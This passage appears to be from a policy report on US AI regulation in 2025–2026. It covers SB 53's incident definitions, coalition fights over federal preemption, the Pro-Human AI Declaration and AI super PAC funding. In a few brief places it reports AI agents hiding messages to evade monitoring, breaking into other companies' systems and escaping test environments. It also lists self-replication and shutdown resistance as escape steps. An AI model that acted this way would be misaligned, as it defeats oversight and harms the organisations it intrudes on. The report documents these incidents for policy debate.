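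SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident largely supports him. Loss of control and the theft of a model's weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury, a limit Wiener accepted in 2025 to answer the industry's objections. A company might still have to report a model that deceived its developer to evade monitoring, and agents hiding their messages come fairly close to that. But the deception must also demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it does not count if it occurs in a test designed to elicit it, so a developer would have ample grounds to dispute whether a case qualifies.

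SB 1047 might have done better. The June 2024 text defined incidents to include a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, or a critical failure of the controls on a model, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It did not require that anyone had been hurt. Lawyers could still have disputed the level of risk, but the definition would have covered agents breaking into another company's systems much more easily.

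A wider definition alone would not give Johnston what he wants. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymous, combined summaries, starting in 2027. The European Union's AI Act has a similar weakness. It requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most serious. The European Commission confirmed only after press coverage that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, and it would not say when it had received the report.

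## The fight against federal preemption of state AI laws

Congress had passed almost no AI-specific rules, so state laws were the main restraint on AI companies. From May 2025, the industry's allies in Washington repeatedly tried to block those laws through a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order, a White House framework and a bipartisan House bill. AI safety advocates and watchdogs fought several of these attempts together, until a bill paired preemption with something safety advocates wanted.

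### What preemption would have taken away

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, found that when Congress does this, it usually supplies a federal rule instead. For example, when states began considering their own nutrition labels in the late 1980s, food companies asked for national rules, and Congress wrote tough ones that states could enforce but not change. Campaigners call this kind of rule a ceiling, as opposed to a floor, which is a federal minimum that states may exceed.

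In 2024, 41 states passed 107 laws directly about AI, most of them narrow. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and 17 regulated AI in political advertising. A general ban on such laws would have hurt organisations that had little else in common. Safety advocates would have lost the chance to pass bills like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Child-safety groups wanted rules for chatbots, and unions wanted rules for software that makes decisions about workers. *House Republican Bill Would Block States from Protecting the Public Against AI* (2025), from the anti-monopoly group American Economic Liberties Project, quotes the group's lawyer Lee Hepner as saying the ban would shield "Big Tech monopolies", the insurer UnitedHealth and RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents.

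### The ten-year moratorium

On 14 May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a budget provision that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions for ten years. It contained no federal rules to replace them.

Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organised a letter against the preemption provision within days. The signatories of NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) included Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group that works on catastrophic risk among other dangers of AI. Public Citizen, EPIC, the American Economic Liberties Project and several large unions also signed, as did the Distributed AI Research Institute, which had published an angry reply to the pause letter two years earlier. The organisations expected to disagree about other parts of the budget,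 but wrote that "when it comes to this provision, we are united". They listed harms from unfair rents to cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the list covered each signatory's own concern.

Two days later, Encode, Common Sense Media, the children's group Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance led a second letter, which 77 organisations signed (Common Sense Media, 2025). The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* lists Encode's reasons as deepfake pornography and scams against the elderly; catastrophe was not the main focus of its campaign. Encode's stated reasons were good arguments for persuading senators, but they would have taught senators little about loss of control.

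In June the moratorium's Senate supporters tied it to billions of dollars in broadband funding to satisfy the chamber's budget rules. More than 140 organisations signed a new Demand Progress letter, *Senate AI Moratorium Worse than House Version*. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) reported that over 50 civil rights organisations, including Public Citizen, had also written to senators. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

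### Explaining the 99–1 vote

J.B. Branch of Public Citizen credited "massive public pressure" in a statement published by the AI Now Institute. In a later press release, Public Citizen described the winners as an alliance of Democrats, Republicans, social conservatives, parents' groups, medical professionals and child-protection groups, but did not list AI safety groups.

Democrats had little reason to support a provision in a Republican budget bill, so Republicans decided whether it passed. A letter from Greenpeace and the service workers' union is unlikely to have persuaded many of them. Republican state officials probably had more influence. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) reports that 17 Republican governors wrote to oppose the moratorium. In a separate letter, 260 state legislators from all 50 states did the same. They were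 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers' Request to Oppose AI Preemption*.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the effort to remove the provision, said it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". It also threatened Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people against unauthorised AI replicas. In June 2026, however, she was reportedly negotiating with the White House to accept preemption in exchange for bills on children's safety and digital replicas. *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that favours preemption, criticised the proposed bargain, arguing that each issue would undermine the others.

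The coalition's best claim to credit for the result is indirect. According to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, the organisers of the state legislators' letter included Encode, ARI, Common Sense Media, the Transparency Coalition and Mothers Against Media Addiction. Its lead signatories were a South Carolina Republican and a South Dakota Democrat. Safety and child-safety groups had therefore worked together to mobilise the kind of people Republican senators listen to. That is a larger contribution than adding a name to a long list, though nobody has shown that the letter changed a particular vote.

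The margin is a poor guide to how close the moratorium came to passing, because senators gained nothing by going on record for it once it was clearly going to lose. Republican state officials and a few Republican senators probably deserve most of the credit for defeating it, with the coalition helping to organise the officials and supply the arguments.

### The People's AI Action Plan

After the victory, the watchdogs launched the "People's AI Action Plan" later in July 2025 in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which was due on 23 July. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, Encode, ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI did not join. But Public Citizen, EPIC, the American Economic Liberties Project and the Distributed AI Research Institute did, and all four had signed the letter of 19 May with Encode.

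The coalition's launch statement helps explain the difference. The members wanted good jobs, clean energy, safe online spaces for children and relief from "tech monopolies". They thought teachers, workers, healthcare providers, parents and the communities most affected should drive decisions about where AI is used, including decisions "that some AI technologies are never used at all". They did not mention catastrophic risk. There is no public sign that safety groups asked to join or were turned away, but the plan included little of what safety advocates wanted. Groups had been able to oppose the moratorium without agreeing on what should replace it.

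### The defence bill

In November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Tech Oversight Project's *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025) announced that the "AI Moratorium Defeating Coalition" was already fighting back.

This time, more than 250 organisations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). Encode signed again, joined by the Alliance for Secure AI. Other signatories included AI Now, Public Citizen, the Tech Oversight Project and two anti-monopoly groups, the Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project. Demand Progress had reused most of its wording from May, which made signing easy, so the long list of names is only modest evidence of close cooperation.

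Other opponents wrote separately:

- More than 290 state legislators signed a letter that ARI publicised, as MacKenzie, in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, reported.
- Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties sent theirs on 25 November, according to NAAG (2025), their national association.
- Whistleblower and anti-corruption groups wrote on 2 December, in Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), to defend state protections for people who report dangers inside AI companies.

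House Republicans were meanwhile considering a version of the Kids Online Safety Act. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project (2025) called it "toxic and toothless" and accused the Republicans of offering it to win a permanent ban on state AI laws. The offer was aimed at child-safety groups, so preemption's supporters were trying to win over other parts of the coalition with concessions, as well as AI safety advocates. The final defence bill, which Congress published on 7 December, did not include preemption.

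### The executive order

Four days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC director Alan Butler's argument that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He was right that the order could not repeal anything by itself. But lawsuits and lost funding can make a state legislature more cautious, and the coalition had twice won by lobbying Congress, which did not have to vote on the order. On the other side, the free-market group Americans for Prosperity (2026) and its allies urged Congress in January 2026 to adopt a "temporary federal preemption framework".

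Colorado is the most plausible case of a state retreating under pressure. Its 2024 AI Act, the broadest state law of its kind, would have required developers to guard against discrimination in areas such as housing and employment. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not be the only cause, since Polis had expressed doubts about the original law and legislators had already delayed it in 2025.

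The order did not stop other states from legislating. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked the governor to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by June states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warnings.

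In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that a state AI law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the agency had no power to preempt state law.

### Conservatives after the antitrust alliance

The anti-monopoly groups once had different conservative allies. In April 2025 Lina Khan, President Biden's FTC chair, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, posed for a photograph together at a Washington summit on competition. Both wanted to curb the largest technology companies. Axios noted at the time that most Republicans were sceptical of new antitrust laws, and that Trump was open to flattery and donations from the companies.

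By late that year the partnership had collapsed, according to Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance*. The administration wanted rapid AI development and had become friendly with tech companies. Nidhi Hegde of the American Economic Liberties Project said Trump had "dropped any pretense of taking on Big Tech's power". Bannon was calling for an investigation into the immigration status of Zohran Mamdani, New York's mayor-elect, whose transition team Khan was helping to lead.

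AI was only one cause. Many conservatives had supported antitrust action because they thought the companies censored them, and that complaint became less urgent once the companies made peace with Trump. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative think tank, offered Axios two explanations: either the executives had captured the White House, or officials sincerely believed that AI was too new and disruptive for the old approach to regulation.

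On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that called for some protection of children and a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. EPIC described it as "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Three days later conservative and child-safety groups launched the Alliance for a Better Future, with Littlejohn as chairman of its policy council. Its members included the Institute for Family Studies, the American Principles Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* reported that the alliance planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026. Axios also listed the Heritage Foundation as a member, but according to a correction in *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (Mitchell, 2026), Heritage does not belong.

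The new alliance had different aims from the old one. Khan and Bannon had talked about breaking up companies, whereas the Alliance for a Better Future wanted to safeguard children and preserve state protections. An anti-monopoly group could find conservatives to oppose preemption, even though it could no longer expect much conservative help with a merger case. In June 2026 Representative Chip Roy of Texas, one of the most conservative members of the House, called preemption a "non-starter".

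### Trading preemption for federal rules

In May 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had helped defeat the moratorium, was close to a deal on preemption with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. In a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), nearly 50 organisations asked her to "reject any deal that would preempt state AI laws" and to say publicly that she would not support one. The Future of Life Institute and Encode signed it with Public Citizen, the American Economic Liberties Project, Greenpeace and the conservative-aligned National Center on Sexual Exploitation.

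Trahan and Obernolte released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would require frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to outside audits. In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people and companies used AI, and general state consumer protection and civil rights laws would remain in force.

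Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI favoured the audits but told the Washington Examiner that "the states should continue to lead on AI protections" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). Haworth objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Branch called it "a disastrous proposal" in Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) and doubted the government would have the staff to enforce it.

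Later that month Demand Progress (2026) organised another letter, signed by more than 130 groups. They argued in Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* that nobody could separate the development of AI from its use. If a state forbade chatbots to help people build biological weapons, a company would comply mainly by training its model to refuse, so its lawyers could say the state was regulating development. An attorney general with a small budget might drop the case even if the company's argument was weak. The groups supported their claim by citing the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which treat filters added after training as a thin last defence. The argument is fairly strong, but it is a prediction about how companies would litigate.

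Safety groups signed all five of the main coalition letters, but seldom the same groups:

| Letter | Target | Safety groups | Watchdogs included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Encode, ARI | Public Citizen, EPIC, American Economic Liberties Project |
| 21 May 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Encode | Common Sense Media, Fairplay |
| 19 November 2025 | Defence bill | Encode, Alliance for Secure AI | Public Citizen, AI Now, Open Markets Institute, Tech Oversight Project |
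| 21 May 2026 | Obernolte–Trahan talks | Future of Life Institute, Encode | Tech Oversight Project, Public Citizen, American Economic Liberties Project |
| 18 June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Alliance for Secure AI | Public Citizen, AI Now, Open Markets Institute, Tech Oversight Project |

In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the safety provisions. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their authority over matters such as children's safety. The federal government could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

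Several people on the safety side now sounded willing to compromise on preemption. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Trahan's office, quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had urged Trahan two months earlier to reject any preemption. He called the revision "very much a step in the right direction" but said important issues remained. Anton Leicht, the sceptic of mass movements, thought the bill "actually worth going for". The Alliance for a Better Future also praised it, although one of its members, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, had signed both 2026 letters. Trahan's office chose favourable quotations, and Calvin's was not an endorsement.

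Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was more critical. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, its president, Brad Carson, pointed out that the bill would preempt the state rules immediately, while the market for auditors would take years to develop. The bill also set no expiration date for preemption, gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, and initially let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model.

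At least one watchdog backed the FRONTIER Act. The consumer group Public Knowledge had signed both the 19 May and 19 November 2025 letters, belonged to the People's AI Action Plan and opposed the June draft. It then supported the Act, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"* from Rep. Trahan's office, because the narrower preemption had answered its main objection.

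Still, the bargain is better for a typical safety advocate than for a typical watchdog. The safety advocate gives up future state laws on catastrophic risk and gets national rules on it, including compulsory audits that California has not enacted. A watchdog concerned with rents, hiring or children's chatbots gets few new rules and has to hope that courts will not interpret the ban to cover the state laws it relies on. The signatories of the June letter left room for a deal. They asked Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it", and said Congress should not erase state laws until it could offer far stronger protection in each area.

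### After the midterms

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives their margins as at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version of the FRONTIER Act that adopted the floor, under which state laws more protective than the bill would stand and weaker ones would be preempted. It would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

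The National Governors Association took a similar position three days later. Its members, from both parties, asked Congress to handle national and international risks while leaving states room to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, proposed a similar division of responsibility at a panel in Washington on 1 December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia rejected even a temporary ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest protections that any state had adopted. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, still wanted one consistent national standard.

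A floor would answer most of the watchdogs' objections, but someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective. A state might require faster incident reports than the federal law does, but from fewer companies, and a developer could argue in court that the state's rule was weaker overall. A floor would also give companies much less reason to support the bill, since they would still face different rules in different states. Democrats would need some Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and then Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. At the end of November, Trahan had still not released the full text.

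## The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026

The Future of Life Institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration on 4 March 2026. It was more ambitious than opposing federal preemption, which organisations could do without agreeing on what AI laws should contain. Its 33 principles cover both loss of control and corporate power, and its signatories include AI safety advocates, tech-accountability watchdogs, unions, churches and conservative groups.

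### Workshops and a secret meeting

The coalition wrote the declaration at several in-person workshops and finalised it after a larger gathering in New Orleans, according to the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). About 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a Marriott there. None of them knew who else the institute had invited until they walked into the room, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), the Institute for Family Studies' copy of a report by The Verge. Church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives, and progressives who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president met pro-Trump commentators. The Verge placed the meeting in early January, but the institute's published document gives the dates as 26–28 January.

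Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, told the guests that 95% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted AI regulated, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*.

The organisers deliberately left out the AI industry. Technology executives had attended the institute's best-known earlier conference, at Asilomar in California in 2017. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears* reports that Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures programme, said corporate influence had dominated such discussions. Excluding the industry removed one of the watchdogs' main grievances from 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement.

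Although the industry was excluded from the meeting, a few engineers at Meta and Google DeepMind later signed the declaration as individuals.

The institute kept some control over the text by writing the preamble itself, according to a note in the Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), a version from the New Orleans meeting. The preamble warns of a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and positions of authority. The phrase suited the coalition because a teacher worried about her job and a researcher worried about extinction could both object to being replaced.

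### The 33 principles

The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), has 33 principles under five headings, although Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, an Agence France-Presse report, gives the number as 34. The table sorts the principles by which group had campaigned for similar ideas before. Some could reasonably go in a different column.

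| Heading | Safety advocates | Watchdogs | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | Human control of AI; power to override it; no superintelligence for now; off-switches; no designs that resist shutdown | | Independent oversight; honesty about what systems can do | |
| Avoiding concentration of power | No irreversible loss of future options | No monopolies; shared prosperity; no bailouts or exemptions from oversight; AI that solves real problems | Democratic support for major changes | |
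| Protecting the human experience | | Protection of children; testing of chatbots before release; no addictive design | Labels on AI-generated content; no AI posing as human | Family and community bonds; children's healthy development |
| Human agency and liberty | | Rights over personal data; psychological privacy | Trustworthy AI | No legal personhood for AI; freedom of speech and religion; no enfeebling of users |
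| Responsibility and accountability | | No use of AI to escape liability; criminal penalties for executives; no regulatory capture; professional duties of care | Liability for developers; independent safety standards; explanations of failures | |

On this count, 13 principles come mainly from the watchdogs and six from the safety advocates, while nine belong to both and five to neither. The safety advocates' six include the most drastic. The declaration would prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. It would also ban systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. These are close to the steps by which safety advocates expect an AI system to escape control. No American state had gone nearly as far.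 California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk but does not restrict what they build.

The watchdogs' principles are firmest on liability. A company could not avoid responsibility by blaming its AI. Developers and the businesses using their systems would be liable for defects, false claims about what a system can do, and inadequate safety controls. People would have long enough to sue over harms that emerge slowly. Executives responsible for prohibited products aimed at children or for catastrophic harm would face criminal penalties, so the same principle covers each group's worst fear.

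The text is much vaguer about market power. The signatories agree that AI monopolies "must be avoided", but the declaration does not explain how. It contains nothing as specific as the Zero Trust groups' proposed ban on cloud providers owning AI businesses. Someone could sign it and still find Microsoft's stake in OpenAI acceptable. The Project Liberty Institute, a technology-policy nonprofit, signed with a note that the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration".

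Most of the nine shared principles concern disclosure, liability or independent scrutiny, as one would expect if shared distrust unites the two groups. The call for clear labels revives their agreement about watermarks, which the quarrel of 2023 had obscured.

The principles on family, faith and legal personhood presumably reflect the views of the religious and conservative participants. Watchdogs also had reason to like the ban on personhood, since Gebru and her co-authors had complained that talk of "digital minds" shifted responsibility from companies to their software.

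### Who signed and who did not

The Future of Life Institute published a long list of signatories alongside its *New Poll* (2026). By mid-April, the safety organisations on the list included Encode, the Alliance for Secure AI, ControlAI, PauseAI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The watchdogs included Public Citizen, the Tech Oversight Project, Demand Progress's education fund, the Economic Security Project, TechEquity, Common Cause and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Public Citizen's founder, Ralph Nader, and both of its current co-presidents also signed.

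The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the country's largest union federation, also joined. Supporters from the right included Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the Institute for Family Studies and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, was also on the list.

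The main anti-monopoly groups, including the Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project, were not on the April list. AI Now, EPIC and Accountable Tech, the three groups behind the Zero Trust framework, were also absent, as was the Distributed AI Research Institute, which had published the reply to the pause letter.

The list does not show whether these groups declined, received no invitation or did not get round to signing. Hostility to the Future of Life Institute probably does not fully explain their absence, because the American Economic Liberties Project signed a letter against preemption with it in May. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, signed the declaration as president of the Signal Foundation. The Center for AI Safety and Americans for Responsible Innovation also did not sign as organisations, although members of their staff did.

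Still, the watchdogs that did not sign include those with the most detailed plans for restructuring the industry. The declaration contained little they could use in a merger case or a bill to separate cloud companies from AI developers. That may be one reason they did not sign, and it certainly limited what they would have gained by signing.

In November the declaration's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), listed 313 organisations and more than 900 individuals, the same numbers as in July. The total is a poor measure of strength because the April list included a travel agency and several one-person consultancies, and named the Transparency Coalition twice.

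### Comparison with the superintelligence statement

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute had released a narrower statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and scientific consensus that it would be safe. The declaration's third principle repeats this demand almost word for word, so comparing the two lists gives some idea of what the other 32 principles added.

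They added little political range. A summary of the October announcement, on the same page as Hardin's press release, lists Bannon, Beck, Rice, Yoshua Bengio, Richard Branson and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt among the first signatories. All six later signed the declaration. The unlikely alliance of Bannon and Rice, which drew much of the attention in March, had therefore already formed around superintelligence alone. Some well-known supporters of the October statement were not on the declaration's April list, among them Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former Irish president Mary Robinson.

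The clearest change was the number of organisations. In October the institute had promoted scientists, politicians and celebrities. In March it could also announce a teachers' union, an actors' union, church bodies and Public Citizen. Organisations are generally more useful to a campaign than famous individuals, because they have members, lobbyists and staff who can work on a bill for months.

The new principles on corporate power probably helped to attract Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project, but their effect is hard to separate from that of other changes. The institute had also added principles about children, families and privacy, and had invited organisations to help with the drafting. A teachers' union could have joined out of concern about pupils' emotional attachments to chatbots, or about the threat to its members' jobs. The language about monopolies should have appealed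 most to anti-monopoly groups, but at least two of the most prominent did not sign.

### The poll and the advertisements

To show that the public agreed, the institute surveyed 1,004 likely US voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026. It weighted the sample by gender, race, education, age and vote in the 2024 presidential election, and reported a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points.

The headline question asked respondents to choose between two visions of AI. In the first, AI would serve people without replacing them, humans would stay in charge, society would prevent concentrated power, children and relationships would be protected, privacy rights would be strong, and companies would be accountable for harm. In the second, AI would advance quickly without heavy rules, safety would come mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets would decide what worked. Respondents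 preferred the first by 80% to 10%, with support from 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters.

This question nearly guaranteed a large majority. The first option combined so many attractive aims that people who cared only about children, or only about privacy, had a reason to choose it. The second option included hardly any of the benefits that supporters of rapid development expect, such as new medicines or higher growth.

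The narrower questions are more informative. Voters preferred preventing AI monopolies, by 69% to 16%, to the view that concentration is natural and policy should not punish size "with antitrust or forced sharing". They agreed by 69% to 9% that superintelligence should be prohibited until scientists agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Larger majorities supported off-switches (83%) and criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited products aimed at children or for catastrophic harm (77%). Each group's most distinctive demand was therefore popular, though somewhat less so than ideas the two groups can more easily share.

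None of these questions measured how much voters cared. People can agree with a statement in a survey and never think about it when they vote. The institute called its results "a clear mandate for policymakers", which is more than an agree-or-disagree poll can establish.

In February the institute also launched an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million, in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. According to Dawn, the institute chose states where people were already feeling AI's economic effects. All five were also electing a senator that November. The institute ran the campaign under its own name, and there is no sign that the watchdogs who signed the declaration shared control of the money.

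### Does signing commit anyone?

Critics could argue that the declaration commits nobody to anything, since its signatories include both Bannon and the Progressive Democrats of America. The wording supports this criticism, because signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles. Any of them could oppose a bill that put a principle into law and say they had endorsed only the general idea. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute published a separate statement to stress that it was endorsing the spirit of the principles.

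The institute's earlier appeals are not encouraging either. Elon Musk signed the pause letter in 2023 and then founded the AI company xAI. Cuthbertson (2026) notes that other signatories also started AI ventures and that the industry ignored both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement (*Yeni yapay zeka bildirisi beklenmedik kesimleri birleştirdi*, a Turkish translation of an article in The Independent).

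By November 2026 no member of Congress appeared to have introduced a bill based on the declaration. Five days after the release, the institute did announce a partnership with Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, under which state agencies would work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The partnership fits the declaration's principles on children and mental health, but it involved only one signatory, and the two sides had presumably been discussing it before March.

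The best example of joint action is the letter of 21 May 2026 to Representative Lori Trahan against a deal on preemption. The Future of Life Institute had not signed any of the three main coalition letters against preemption in 2025, but it signed this one with Public Citizen, the Tech Oversight Project and Encode, all three of which had endorsed the declaration. The institute may have joined the watchdogs' campaign because people who met while drafting the declaration later asked each other for signatures. The declaration cannot explain why the other three groups signed, since they had opposed preemption long before it.

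Ekō, the campaign group that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, set out to collect a million public signatures before delivering the declaration to policymakers and executives. Its petition, *Pro Human Declaration*, was still open in November. Ekō presents the declaration mainly as a response to billionaires such as Musk and Sam Altman, who it says want to keep AI unregulated and "rake in the profits".

Politicians who spoke at the institute's Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day event in Washington on 15 September, focused much more on superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026), Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running, a complete ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Greg Casar, the Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, also wanted a ban. Texas Republican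 Chip Roy spoke about unemployment and the dignity of work, as The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) reports. According to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day.

These were significant demands from prominent politicians, but the declaration was only one possible influence on them. In the preceding days, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had also supported slowing down, after AI models had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. Their support let opponents question the companies' motives. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the FTC, compared companies that endorse guardrails to AT&T, which he said had sought regulation in 1913 to eliminate its competitors. The comparison applies poorly to the declaration itself, because its organisers had kept companies out of the drafting and included a principle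 against regulatory capture. President Trump called the warnings about AI part of a "hoax".

The declaration also left out the two questions that most divided its potential supporters in 2026: whether Congress may displace state AI laws, and whether competing developers may agree to slow down. A signatory could support or oppose the FRONTIER Act without contradicting the text. This probably made the declaration easier to sign, but it also left the coalition without an agreed position when Trahan and Obernolte were negotiating over preemption.

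The organisers described the declaration as the starting point for a larger coalition that would press governments to act, and Aguirre hoped it would be a "North Star" for a growing movement. By that standard the Assembly counts as progress, since members of both parties came to an event that a safety organisation had arranged. Kleinman (2026), the institute's head of US policy, went further after the midterm elections, declaring in *Statement*, a response to the Senate results on 5 November, that "the pro-human movement is winning". Democrats had just won both houses, but voters had many reasons to reject the president's party, and several of the declaration's best-known signatories had spent years trying to elect Republicans.

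## Election money in 2026 and who pays for advocacy

The Future of Life Institute's advertising budget of up to $8 million was modest by 2026 standards. Political committees known as AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Anthropic and its chief executive helped fund the largest network in favour of stricter AI rules, which is awkward for watchdogs, who distrust frontier developers in general.

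### What a super PAC may do

A super PAC may raise unlimited amounts from individuals, companies and unions, and may spend unlimited amounts to help elect or defeat federal candidates. It may not give money to candidates or parties, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. It also may not plan its advertisements with a candidate or party, according to the FEC's *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers*.

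These disclosure rules have a large gap. A donor can give through another organisation, and the super PAC may then report only that organisation's name. Nonprofits called 501(c)(4)s, which can campaign on issues, don't have to disclose their donors. The two largest AI networks each combine super PACs with a 501(c)(4), so election filings show only part of their funding.

### Three networks

The AI industry's main network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. It advocates light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws, and preemption is the issue behind much of its spending. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers January to March, lists $25 million from A16Z Capital Management, attributed equally to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*,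 part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White, lists an earlier $25 million from the two men in August 2025 and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna that September.

The lead committee bought no election advertisements in its own name that quarter. It spent about $350,000 on running costs and gave $10 million to other political committees. The network's advertisements come mostly from its two party arms, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

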